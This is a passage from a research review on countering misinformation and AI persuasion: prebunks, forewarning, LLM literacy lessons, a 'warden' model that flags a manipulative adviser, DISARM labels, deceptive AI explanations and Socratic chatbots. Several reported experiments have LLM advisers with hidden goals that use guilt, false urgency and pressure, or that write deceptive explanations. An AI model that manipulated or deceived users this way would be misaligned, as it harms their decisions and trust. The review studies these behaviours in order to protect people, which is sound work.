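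The cause is unclear, because the October experiment did not ask participants to rate any true claims about elections and so cannot rule out general distrust. The rise in confidence in the national count is evidence against general distrust, but it is consistent with another kind of response bias. The prebunks may have improved people's opinion of elections in general, which would make them doubt any bad news about elections, true or false.

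Some bad news about elections is true. In 2020, officials in Antrim County, Michigan, published results that wrongly showed Joe Biden ahead, then corrected them. The judge quoted in the August article on hacking had written that the risks were "neither hypothetical nor remote" and criticised state officials for not taking them more seriously. The model's prebunk on hacking advised readers to check alarming claims about such vulnerabilities with election officials and nonpartisan experts. A reader who consulted only the officials might dismiss justified warnings as well as false rumours.

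The August experiment did include five true statements about elections. Linegar and colleagues write that prebunked participants believed these more, but neither their text nor their regression tables give the size of the increase. The variable names suggest that the true statements came from CISA, whose material the model had used to write the prebunks. If so, the increase shows that people learned reassuring facts, which is useful, but not that they could still recognise a true report of a problem. The researchers had also planned to test whether a prebunk on one myth lowered belief in all five, but left this out of their discussion for lack of space.

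### AI text and human text

The August paper's abstract states that purely AI-generated messages were as effective as human-reviewed ones. This claim is narrower than it sounds because an LLM wrote all five prebunks. The researchers developed their instructions using the myth about widespread fraud, reading each draft, changing the instructions and generating a new one until they wanted no further edits. They then used the final instructions for the other four myths without reviewing the results in this way. Those instructions included a finished example to imitate, and all five prebunks open with the same two sentences. So the "purely AI-generated" texts also depended on human work, though the researchers had to do it only once.

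The reviewed prebunk lowered belief by 0.48 points, and the other four lowered it by an average of 0.57. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 points in favor of the reviewed prebunk to about 0.4 in favor of the others. Confidence in the national count rose by 0.31 points with the reviewed prebunk and by 0.16 with the others, a difference that was also not significant.

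These comparisons also involve different myths. The reviewed text dealt only with fraud, so a difference between it and the others could come from the myth, the Breitbart article or the review. A better test would have compared reviewed and unreviewed prebunks for each myth.

The 2026 paper describes the 2024 paper as finding no evidence that AI-written prebunks were less effective than human-written ones. However, the 2024 paper acknowledges that its design could not compare the two directly, because no participant read a human-written prebunk.

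Review did not catch every mistake. The approved text on fraud describes a recount of 2.1 million ballots in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which Biden gained 99 votes and Trump lost 261. It gives these changes as 0.0017% of the votes, but 360 out of 2.1 million is 0.017%, ten times as much. Both figures are tiny, so the point still holds, but a sceptical reader who checked the calculation would have a reason to distrust the rest.

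Studies of persuasion in general compare AI and human text more directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that tested LLMs against human persuaders on subjects such as vaccination, government policy and propaganda. On average the LLMs were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no detectable difference.

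The results behind this average differed a good deal, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so an LLM may do better than people in one setting and worse in another. None of the seven studies tested prebunks, and persuading someone of a new idea is a different task from preparing them to resist one. Still, an LLM that can write a convincing message in favour of vaccination can probably write a convincing refutation of a rumour about vaccines.

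The results are also old for this field. Hölbling and colleagues finished their search in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current models are much more capable, so any change in the comparison has probably favoured the LLMs.

### Article and conversation

Before the October experiment, Linegar and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. But the article appeared to reduce belief in the targeted rumour more, lowering it by 0.61 points compared with 0.27 for the chatbot. The chatbot raised confidence in the national count by 0.16 points, while the article had no effect on it.

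The researchers put little weight on either difference because they had assigned 4,808 people to the chatbot and only 624 to the article. They wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot and already had evidence from August that articles could work. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the chatbot estimate, which came from a group 7.7 times as large, was about 2.8 times as precise. The article's effect on belief could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 0.9 points.

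The comparison between the two formats is imprecise because one group was smaller than the other. One of the researchers' analyses put the article's advantage at 0.37 points, with a range from about zero to 0.74. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a point, which is larger than the whole effect of the prebunks. With equal groups, a difference of about 0.3 points would have been enough.

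The chatbot may have done worse partly because some participants barely used it. They had to leave the survey for a separate chat page, and 31% of those assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages. The researchers included these people in the analysis, which is the right way to estimate the effect of offering people a chatbot. If they gained nothing from it, the effect on everyone else would be about 0.4 points, which is closer to the article's effect.

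People were also slightly less willing to talk about election fraud than about the placebo topics. The gap was largest among Republicans: 64% sent at least three messages in the prebunking chat, compared with 71% in the placebo chat. Republicans believed the rumours most strongly at the start, so a campaign that relied on conversation could lose some of the people it most wanted to reach.

The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether LLMs do better against human persuaders in conversations than in single messages. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference when they considered the format alone. When they also accounted for the model and the subject, LLMs did better in conversation by about half a standard deviation. But this second analysis estimated the influence of several factors from only twelve results, and they warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data.

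Current evidence suggests that an article reduces belief in a rumour at least as well as a scripted chat with the same facts. An article is also cheaper, and researchers can check it before anyone reads it. Less scripted conversations, such as the dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, may still have an advantage.

### Tailoring the prebunk to the reader

Neither of Linegar's experiments tested tailoring. In August, everyone assigned to a given myth read the same text. In October, the chatbot could answer a question or an objection and then tried to return to its script, but it used the same material with everyone. The meta-analysis provides little evidence on tailoring, because only one of its seven studies, an experiment with 300 people, personalised the messages.

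The best reason to expect tailoring to help comes from the conspiracy dialogues, where an LLM replied to the evidence each person had given for their belief. But someone who has never heard a rumour has no reasons for believing it, so a model writing a prebunk would have to tailor it to something else, such as which sources the person trusts or how much they know about how officials count votes.

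Many people in these experiments, however, had probably heard the rumours already. In August, 44% rated their assigned myth above 5 before reading anything, so for them the prebunk was partly a correction. An LLM could have asked these people what had convinced them and built its refutation around the answer. But the October chatbot asked for people's reactions only after presenting its own arguments.

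## Warnings and AI advice at the moment of persuasion

A prebunk about ghost voters helps only if readers later encounter that rumour and still remember the rebuttal. A warning given just before or during an attempt to persuade doesn't require predicting the rumour or remembering a rebuttal, because it conveys only that someone wants to change the listener's mind. Psychologists call this forewarning and have studied it since the early 1960s. AI systems can now also comment on each message as it arrives.

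### Why a warning creates resistance

In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled the older experiments. In 17 studies, researchers gave people a message that went against their own opinion and warned some of them beforehand. Those who were warned ended 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position than those who were not.

People who are warned about a message on a subject that matters to them start to argue against it. They think of objections and of reasons for their own view, and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported in 1977 that this begins before the message arrives. People may also resent being pressured, a reaction called reactance, which doesn't require them to think about the subject. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned listeners either ten minutes before a speech or just before it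 began. Those who knew that the speaker meant to persuade them were harder to persuade.

Warnings reduce persuasion more when people care about the topic. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the topic affected participants directly and by 0.17 when it did not, though the groups were small.

Warnings can also temporarily have the opposite effect. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, warned people had moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was 0.71 when they expected an expert and about zero when they expected someone like themselves. It almost disappeared if the researchers then cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people who expect to lose an argument give way early to avoid feeling gullible. If so, people also adjust their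 answers to protect their self-image, which complicates every study in which researchers tell people that an AI is manipulating them and then ask what they believe.

Messages still seem to persuade people who have been warned, but less. In seven studies that included a group given neither warning nor message, warned people ended 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group, though the estimate is uncertain. Together with the figure of 0.38, this suggests that a warning removes somewhat more than half of a message's effect. Wood and Quinn also found no significant evidence that a warning's effect depended on how strong the message's arguments were. If warned people resist good and bad arguments alike, warnings make them harder to persuade without helping them tell good arguments from bad.

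### Labels before, during and after a headline

A warning about a single false headline can simply label it false. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested when to give such warnings. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

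Tags shown after a headline reduced mistakes a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Tags shown afterward also raised belief in true headlines the most, so people had not merely become more doubtful.

Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after the headline works as feedback. A reader who judges a headline to be true and then learns that it is false is surprised, and surprise helps people remember. Someone who sees "false" first may hardly read the headline, and so may never connect it with the verdict.

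This is weak evidence against inoculation, because the early tags contained no refutation and taught no technique. The test also measured whether people remembered a verdict on a headline they had already seen. People talking with a persuasive chatbot usually have to decide at the end of the chat, so a warning may still help them even if they forget it within a week. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which followed readers of fake political news for two weeks, found that warnings helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

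### Warning people about a persuasive chatbot

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of about sixty words. It told participants that LLMs sometimes make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". Participants then exchanged at least three rounds of messages with an LLM that tried to change their view on a political question.

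The first experiment, with 1,992 Americans, was about housing policy. GPT-4.1 used facts with some participants and emotional appeals with others. The outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. A third group in that experiment saw the general warning and was also told which side the AI would argue, for example that it would try to persuade them that the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

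In the pooled data from both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. A warning that named the direction of persuasion had no detectable advantage over a general one, reducing the change by 3.50 points on a 100-point scale compared with 3.23. Overall trust in AI fell by 0.83 points, which was not significant.

The warnings halved a fairly small shift, and their pooled effect was about 2 points out of 100. The AI argued against each participant's first answer unless that answer was near the middle, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a question twice. Some of the change in both groups was therefore probably drift rather than persuasion. Excluding it would make the warnings' percentage reduction in persuasion larger.

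A more serious gap is that every AI in these experiments was trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand point out that the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so warned participants may have resisted some good arguments along with the bad ones. Trust in AI stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show how people would treat an honest chatbot after such a warning. The best indirect evidence is the *Just the Facts* experiment on conspiracy theories, in which telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect only slightly. Those participants were told only the AI's purpose, whereas Orchinik and Rand also told people that its information might be one-sided.

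### Lower trust without lower influence

An earlier pair of experiments seemed to show that warnings about AI do not work. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), 1,223 Americans read an article, which for most of them was a misleading case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the text, and the byline named either ChatGPT or a human author. The article influenced participants equally whichever name they saw.

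Before reading the article, one group read a passage on why AI text can mislead. In the first experiment, this passage explained that AI systems absorb human biases and can't tell accurate from inaccurate information. The second experiment used a longer version, which added that AI can invent experts and statistics and that people with a hidden agenda can use it to produce misleading arguments. Both versions lowered trust in AI-generated information, but neither significantly reduced agreement with the article's claims.

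After the article, other groups got a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the criticisms of the theory. The correction did reduce the article's influence. The passage and the correction together reduced it further, and people who got both did not differ significantly from people who had never read the article.

The study's test statistics give a rough comparison of how much of the article's influence each measure removed. The square root of each F value is roughly proportional to the gap between the two groups being compared, because all the groups were about the same size.

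| Measure | Experiment | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, after the article | 1 | 10% (not significant) |
| Short passage on AI's flaws, before the article | 1 | 11% (not significant) |
| Longer passage on AI's flaws, before the article | 2 | 30% (not significant) |
| Correction, after the article | 2 | 43% |
| Longer passage and correction | 2 | 76% |

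The experiment shows that debunking worked but leaves it unclear whether the warning did. It doesn't establish that debunking works better than warning, because the effects of the longer passage and the correction did not differ significantly.

Sample size explains part of the contrast with Orchinik and Rand. Spearing's groups had about 100 people each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect in Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, which had nearly 2,000 people, works out to only about 0.15. Spearing's team would probably have missed an effect that small. Their longer passage had an estimated effect of 0.25.

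The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand stressed motive, telling people that someone may have set the AI up to persuade them. Spearing's first passage was about error and had almost no effect, while the second, which mentioned malicious users, did somewhat better. This fits the older research, in which knowing that a speaker means to persuade is enough to create resistance. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't prove that mentioning motive made the difference.

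The two studies also differed in how much participants had to defend. Orchinik and Rand's AI usually argued against an opinion the participant had just stated. Spearing and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which most people have no firm view, so warned readers had no position to protect and little knowledge to argue with. Spearing and colleagues favour lack of knowledge as the explanation. Their readers may have become suspicious of the source but not known what was wrong with the article until the correction explained it.

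Knowledge may also explain why discrediting a source has worked even after people have seen its claims. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) used invented everyday events and found that people relied less on a source's claims once they were told of its conflict of interest or poor record. Spearing's team suggests that readers could use their general knowledge of such situations to think of alternatives, which is harder to do with tax policy.

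### A lesson in being an LLM

Teaching people how LLMs work takes longer than a warning but might prepare them for more than one conversation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a browser lesson in which the user plays a model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then learns to imitate example answers, then picks whichever of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. The lesson also includes examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

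The researchers assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another pressed for money without giving a cause, and the third, a hotel booking assistant, promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

LLMimic reduced the odds of the chatbot persuading a participant by 42%. For instance, if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the LLMimic group would have been. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the plausible range runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so lower trust is unlikely to explain the difference.

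Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, which the researchers class as ethical, so the effect looks more like general resistance than discernment. The researchers see a hopeful pattern in the payments. Among people who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But the lesson had already affected who paid, so these averages compare different kinds of people, and few people in each group paid.

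### The warden, turn by turn

Unlike a warning or a lesson, a warden can respond to what the persuader has just written. Wachowiak and colleagues tested one with 120 participants, each of whom made four decisions with an AI adviser: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. The adviser was honest in two of the four decisions, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the others, such as selling the fund that earned it the highest fee. Half the participants had a warden throughout.

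The warden was a smaller and older model than the manipulative adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, it read the whole conversation so far, but not the adviser's private reasoning. It sent a note only if it detected signs such as false urgency, guilt or growing pressure after a refusal. The note was two or three sentences long, with a risk level and one suggested action. The participant then replied to the adviser. Participants made their final choice after 9 to 11 turns, except in the file scenario, where they made choices during the conversation.

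The warden's notes were specific. When the coding assistant asked for the whole home directory, the warden wrote that this was unnecessary for a website project and a serious security risk. In the board scenario, it identified the tactics as "guilt and peer pressure" and quoted the sentences that used them.

Manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Their success rate fell by 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, though the hiring drop was not significant. An adviser who lists a good candidate's weaknesses may be manipulating the participant or doing the job, and the warden had trouble distinguishing the two.

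That difficulty also produced false alarms. Participants with honest advisers made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring scenario, the warden treated ordinary discussion of trade-offs as steering. In the investment scenario, it presented honest advice to choose the fund with the best expected return as possible manipulation, which reinforced the worries of people already concerned about the worst case. Some of these mistakes were less serious than the figure suggests, because most people who refused an honest request in the file scenario offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed.

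### When a warden does more good than harm

Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how many conversations are manipulative, for the same reason that a lesson in suspicion can harm people who read mostly true news. Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the adviser has a hidden goal. The warden prevents a bad decision in 35.0% of those and causes one in 8.6% of the rest. If both mistakes cost the same, it breaks even when

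35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 0.197. The warden does more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five is manipulative.

The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Giving a thief access to one's files is far worse than making an honest assistant ask for them one at a time. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a needlessly cautious one, the break-even share of manipulative conversations falls to about 2.4%, or one in 42. If only one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, a manipulated decision would have to be about 24 times as harmful for the two harms to balance.

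The 8.6-point estimate could be off by roughly ten points in either direction by chance alone, because each group had only about 120 conversations with honest advisers. The equal-cost threshold could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from near zero to about a third.

Wachowiak's team also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with LLMs playing the users. In the main comparison, the warden cut the success rate of manipulative advisers from 34.7% to 12.3% and that of honest advisers by 14.8 percentage points. The same calculation puts the threshold at about 40%. The simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than the human participants did, so they are a poor guide to people, but the higher figure is a reason not to treat the one-in-five estimate as settled.

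The simulations suggest that sending only high-risk notes could lower the threshold. The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about manipulative advisers as about honest ones, but fewer medium-risk notes, so a medium-risk note was, if anything, a sign that the adviser was honest. Dropping the medium-risk notes might keep much of the protection with fewer drawbacks, although nobody has tested this.

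A more capable warden protected users only modestly better. In the simulations, manipulative advisers succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the user it protected, and 10.8% against one as capable as the adviser. Giving the adviser a profile of the user's personality didn't reliably help it, in the simulations or with people.

Turning a warden on only in risky settings would also help. A stranger's chatbot that asks for money is probably manipulative more than 20% of the time, while a company's IT assistant is probably below that rate. The experiment had equal numbers of honest and manipulative advisers, which is convenient for measuring both effects but far from the mix most people encounter.

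### Labels inside the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, put the explanations into the chat window. They had 488 Americans ask an AI agent for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money, and exchange 7 to 10 messages with it. The agent always had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. About half the participants used the DISARM interface, and the rest had an ordinary chat window.

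Both groups saw the same thing for the first three replies. DISARM users then got a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative, and tags appeared under any earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic. From then on, a small tag under a reply marked the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and identified its hidden aim. A summary in the corner, modelled on a nutrition label, counted the tactics so far.

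The researchers chose this layered design after 12 interviews about an earlier version. People had ignored a detailed, permanent side panel but liked the tags. One said the tags "made it more apparent" that the agent was pushing, which they had felt without knowing how the agent did it.

Belief in the false or harmful statement rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% smaller increase. DISARM users also rated the agent as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Their stated intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the agent did.

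Most of this protection did not come from open argument. Of the 1,927 messages from DISARM users, about 40% contained no resistance, 28% disputed the agent's claims, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who resisted more changed their minds less, but sceptical people may simply have been more inclined to argue.

The effect is large partly because DISARM's labels came from the agent's own record of which tactic it was using, which no real product would have. Smith and colleagues had tried to detect the tactics from the text alone but gave up. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed at only 0.35 to 0.49 when they labelled the same 100 replies, and an LLM classifier agreed with them at no more than 0.11.

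Wachowiak's warden had only the text to go on and still helped, probably because noticing that something is wrong is easier than identifying one of 17 tactics, as DISARM had to do. The warden's errors are also a better guide to what would happen in practice, because DISARM participants never dealt with an honest agent. The DISARM experiment therefore can't show how much harm false alarms from its labels would do, and we can't calculate a break-even share for it.

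### Explanation or only an alert

An alert is easy to provide because a company can show everyone the same sentence. Explaining a particular message is harder because it requires a system that can detect manipulation and describe it accurately, so it matters whether explanations protect people better than alerts do. The experiments mostly don't answer this because they test alerts and explanations together.

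| Study | What people received | What it shows about explanation | Honest material for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brashier and colleagues | A bare "true" or "false" | Nothing, since it tested only an alert | True headlines |
| Orchinik and Rand | An alert about LLMs in general, for some with the direction of persuasion | Nothing about explaining particular messages | None |
| Spearing and colleagues | An explanation of AI's flaws, a correction of the article, or both | The explanation of the source fell short without a correction of the content | None |
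| Fan and colleagues | A lesson on how LLMs work, with no alert during the chat | General explanation may help, compared with an unrelated video | A charity and a hotel assistant |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | An alert, a reason and a suggested action | Tested separately only on simulated users | Honest advisers |
| Smith and colleagues | An alert, an explanation and a running summary | Not separable from the alert | None |

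A bare warning cut persuasion by 48%, the warden cut the success of manipulation by 54%, and DISARM cut belief change by 78%. These differences don't establish that more explanation gives more protection, because the three studies measured different outcomes on different topics, with persuaders of different strength. DISARM's labels were also free of detection errors, and participants in its control group shifted further than those in Orchinik and Rand's, so there was more belief change to prevent.

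The only direct comparison comes from the warden simulations. When Wachowiak's team replaced the warden's full notes with a fixed message that the conversation carried some risk, manipulative advisers succeeded 23 points more often. A standing instruction to be vigilant, which resembles a forewarning, protected simulated users fairly well, though several wardens did better. These users were LLMs that took the warden's advice almost literally, so the advantage of a full note could be smaller for people.

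Even with human participants, better results for full notes would not show that people had understood the manipulation, because the warden often recommended a choice as well as explaining the problem. In the investment scenario, it told one participant to keep to the calculation that favoured the better fund. Someone who follows that advice makes a better decision, but may do so by trusting the warden over the first AI.

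## When the explaining AI is wrong, biased or absent

Trusting a warden without understanding its reasons does no harm as long as the warden is right and always available, because people who accept a correct explanation without checking it still end up with a sound belief. But if people accept explanations mainly because an AI gave them, they will also accept mistaken or slanted ones, as users did when a warden raised false alarms about honest advisers. And if the AI does the reasoning for them, they may be no better at judging misleading arguments without it.

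### Explanations of the wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for wrong answers. The 589 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. Some saw news headlines and others saw trivia. The feedback was either a label alone, such as "This is false", or a label with a reason. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing "This is true because..." or "This is false because...", so it could produce both an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline.

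In their regression model, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason to the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, in each case a little under half the effect of the label alone.

Deceptive explanations also moved ratings further than honest ones, possibly more because of people's initial views than because of the deception itself. Most people judge headlines fairly well, so an honest explanation often confirms their view and leaves their rating little room to move.

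Danry's team also checked the logic of each explanation, counting it as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. The fact that vaccine makers use freeze-drying, for example, doesn't guarantee that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. Participants discounted bad reasoning about false headlines, where invalid deceptive explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones. For true headlines, an invalid reason for doubt worked about as well as a valid one, which fits the general tendency to err towards doubt.

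The researchers see the discount as a reason to teach logic, but the test included only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each, so the discount may come from a handful of texts. Participants who did well on a test of analytical ability were not significantly less susceptible, and those who called themselves knowledgeable about a subject believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

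An AI can also mislead people by mistake. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 2,159 Americans answered questions about 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled only three true, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

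Participants who had to read these fact-checks were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false. They were 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about, perhaps because they took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. Discernment fell by 4.5 points overall, which was not statistically significant, and the six headlines in these two groups account for about 3.5 of those points. Fact-checks by humans raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

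Current models are far more accurate and can search the news, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often AI fact-checkers make mistakes today. It is better evidence of how people react to those mistakes.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ordinary situation, in which the AI is meant to be accurate but sometimes makes mistakes. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three-quarters also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

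The explanations made people follow the AI more often, although only the neutral style differed significantly from showing the AI's prediction alone. They did not make people more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that reliance on the AI rose at least as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

A small gain in accuracy could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people five points more likely to follow it in every case. Their accuracy would rise by 3.5 points from the cases where the AI is right and fall by 1.5 points from the cases where it is wrong. A comparison between groups of 80 people could easily miss that net gain of two points. The gain would come from deferring to an adviser that is usually right, and the same deference would lower accuracy if the adviser were usually wrong.

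### After the chatbot has gone

The experiments in which conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories did not show whether participants became better at judging new claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues adapted the method to test this over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026). They recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain and analysed data from the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

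The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. They judged those items again, then judged new ones without help.

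| Measure | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the chatbot compared with before it | +21.3 |
| New items alone, straight after the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |
| Items judged alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (not significant) |

The 15-point fall came almost entirely from participants missing more fake items. Their accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so they had not become more distrustful, which sceptics of prebunking might have expected.

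It is less clear that the chatbot caused the fall, because no group did the same tasks without it. The last test came at the end of a 40-minute session with up to 36 chatbot exchanges, and people may have put less effort into that test each time. The researchers also divided their 49 items among the sessions, so the items in later sessions may have been harder.

The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, since participants were fresh and two weeks had passed. Scores on that test could plausibly have changed by anything from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Any improvement was therefore probably small, unless the later items were harder, but this doesn't establish that people got worse.

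Participants who had judged an item wrongly switched to the chatbot's answer in 81% of conversations, and those who had judged it correctly kept their answer in 99%. But because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, these figures would look the same whether participants understood its arguments or simply deferred to it.

People's own impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. The researchers classified 27% of participants as having grown more confident that the AI was teaching them something. One participant wrote at the end that they had been "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot checked the stories. The paper quotes this answer as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence, so its classification of participants deserves little weight.

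### Asking instead of telling

Some designers reply that the problem is giving people the verdict. If the AI asks a question instead, the reader has to do the reasoning. For example, a reader of the climate petition might see "Would a degree in computer science tell someone what climate research has found?" instead of a note that the signatories aren't experts.

Much of the support for framing AI explanations as questions comes from *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with 210 people. Participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Some saw an AI's verdict with a conventional explanation, some saw the same kind of information phrased as a question, and others got no help. Those who saw questions were better at judging logically flawed statements than either of the other groups, even though the AI that gave explanations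 was always correct. They were also more inclined to check the information elsewhere.

This is good evidence that questions can make people think harder than explanations do. But participants could see the questions while judging, so the experiment didn't test whether they would judge better without them. Any gain on flawed statements could also come from greater suspicion, since a question beside an argument suggests that something may be wrong with it.

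The idea has spread beyond the laboratory. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends putting questions next to AI output to encourage critical thinking. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with actual users. *Questions* (2025) sorts Socratic questions into types for a "reflection machine" that would question people as they make decisions, partly to support the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires.

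Rani's conversations offer a little more evidence. Participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards, but the correlation of 0.29 was barely significant and could easily be chance, because the researchers examined many conversational strategies. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before each session's conversations, which suggests that people who were already good at the task may have drawn more questions from the chatbot.

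Besides asking questions, an AI may be able to build people's skill by giving its answer and addressing the mistake they are likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict the choice a person would probably make and explain how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved participants' independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. The study was about decisions in general, so it doesn't show whether the method would help with misleading arguments.

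### A Socratic chatbot, a week later

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a questioning chatbot. Its main analysis covered about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The misleading items were real photographs with false captions. One photograph, of a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio, had a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

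The chatbot asked participants whether the caption matched the picture and the evidence, where the claim came from and what other sources showed. It gave its own verdict only at the end. Other groups received links to sources, a written explanation or no correction.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group judged the items better than the control group did, by about 0.10 standard deviations. Links and written explanations produced no significant gain. All three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

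A week later, participants judged items without help, and the chatbot group no longer had an advantage. It had lost 0.10 points relative to the control group on the study's five-point scale, a change just short of statistical significance. Jaidka and colleagues call this a reversal and suggest that the chatbot may have done some harm. But the group's initial lead was only about 0.07 points, so most of the loss was that lead disappearing, and the rest could be chance.

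They also argue that richer, more interactive corrections fade faster, because the effects of the links and the written explanation barely declined, but neither had produced a significant gain in the first place. The firmer finding is that one Socratic conversation left no detectable skill after a week. This doesn't fully test the designers' idea, because the chatbot did eventually give a verdict, and one participant replied, "I will accept this as fact."

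An AI that asks questions can also be biased. "Why did officials wait until midnight to announce the votes?" makes no explicit claim, but anyone who tries to answer it has half accepted that the delay was deliberate. This is an example of the complex question from Hruschka and Appel's lesson. Danry and colleagues warned in 2025 that a deceptive AI that asks questions could be harder to detect than one that makes claims, because people would help build the false conclusion.

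### A tutor for fallacies

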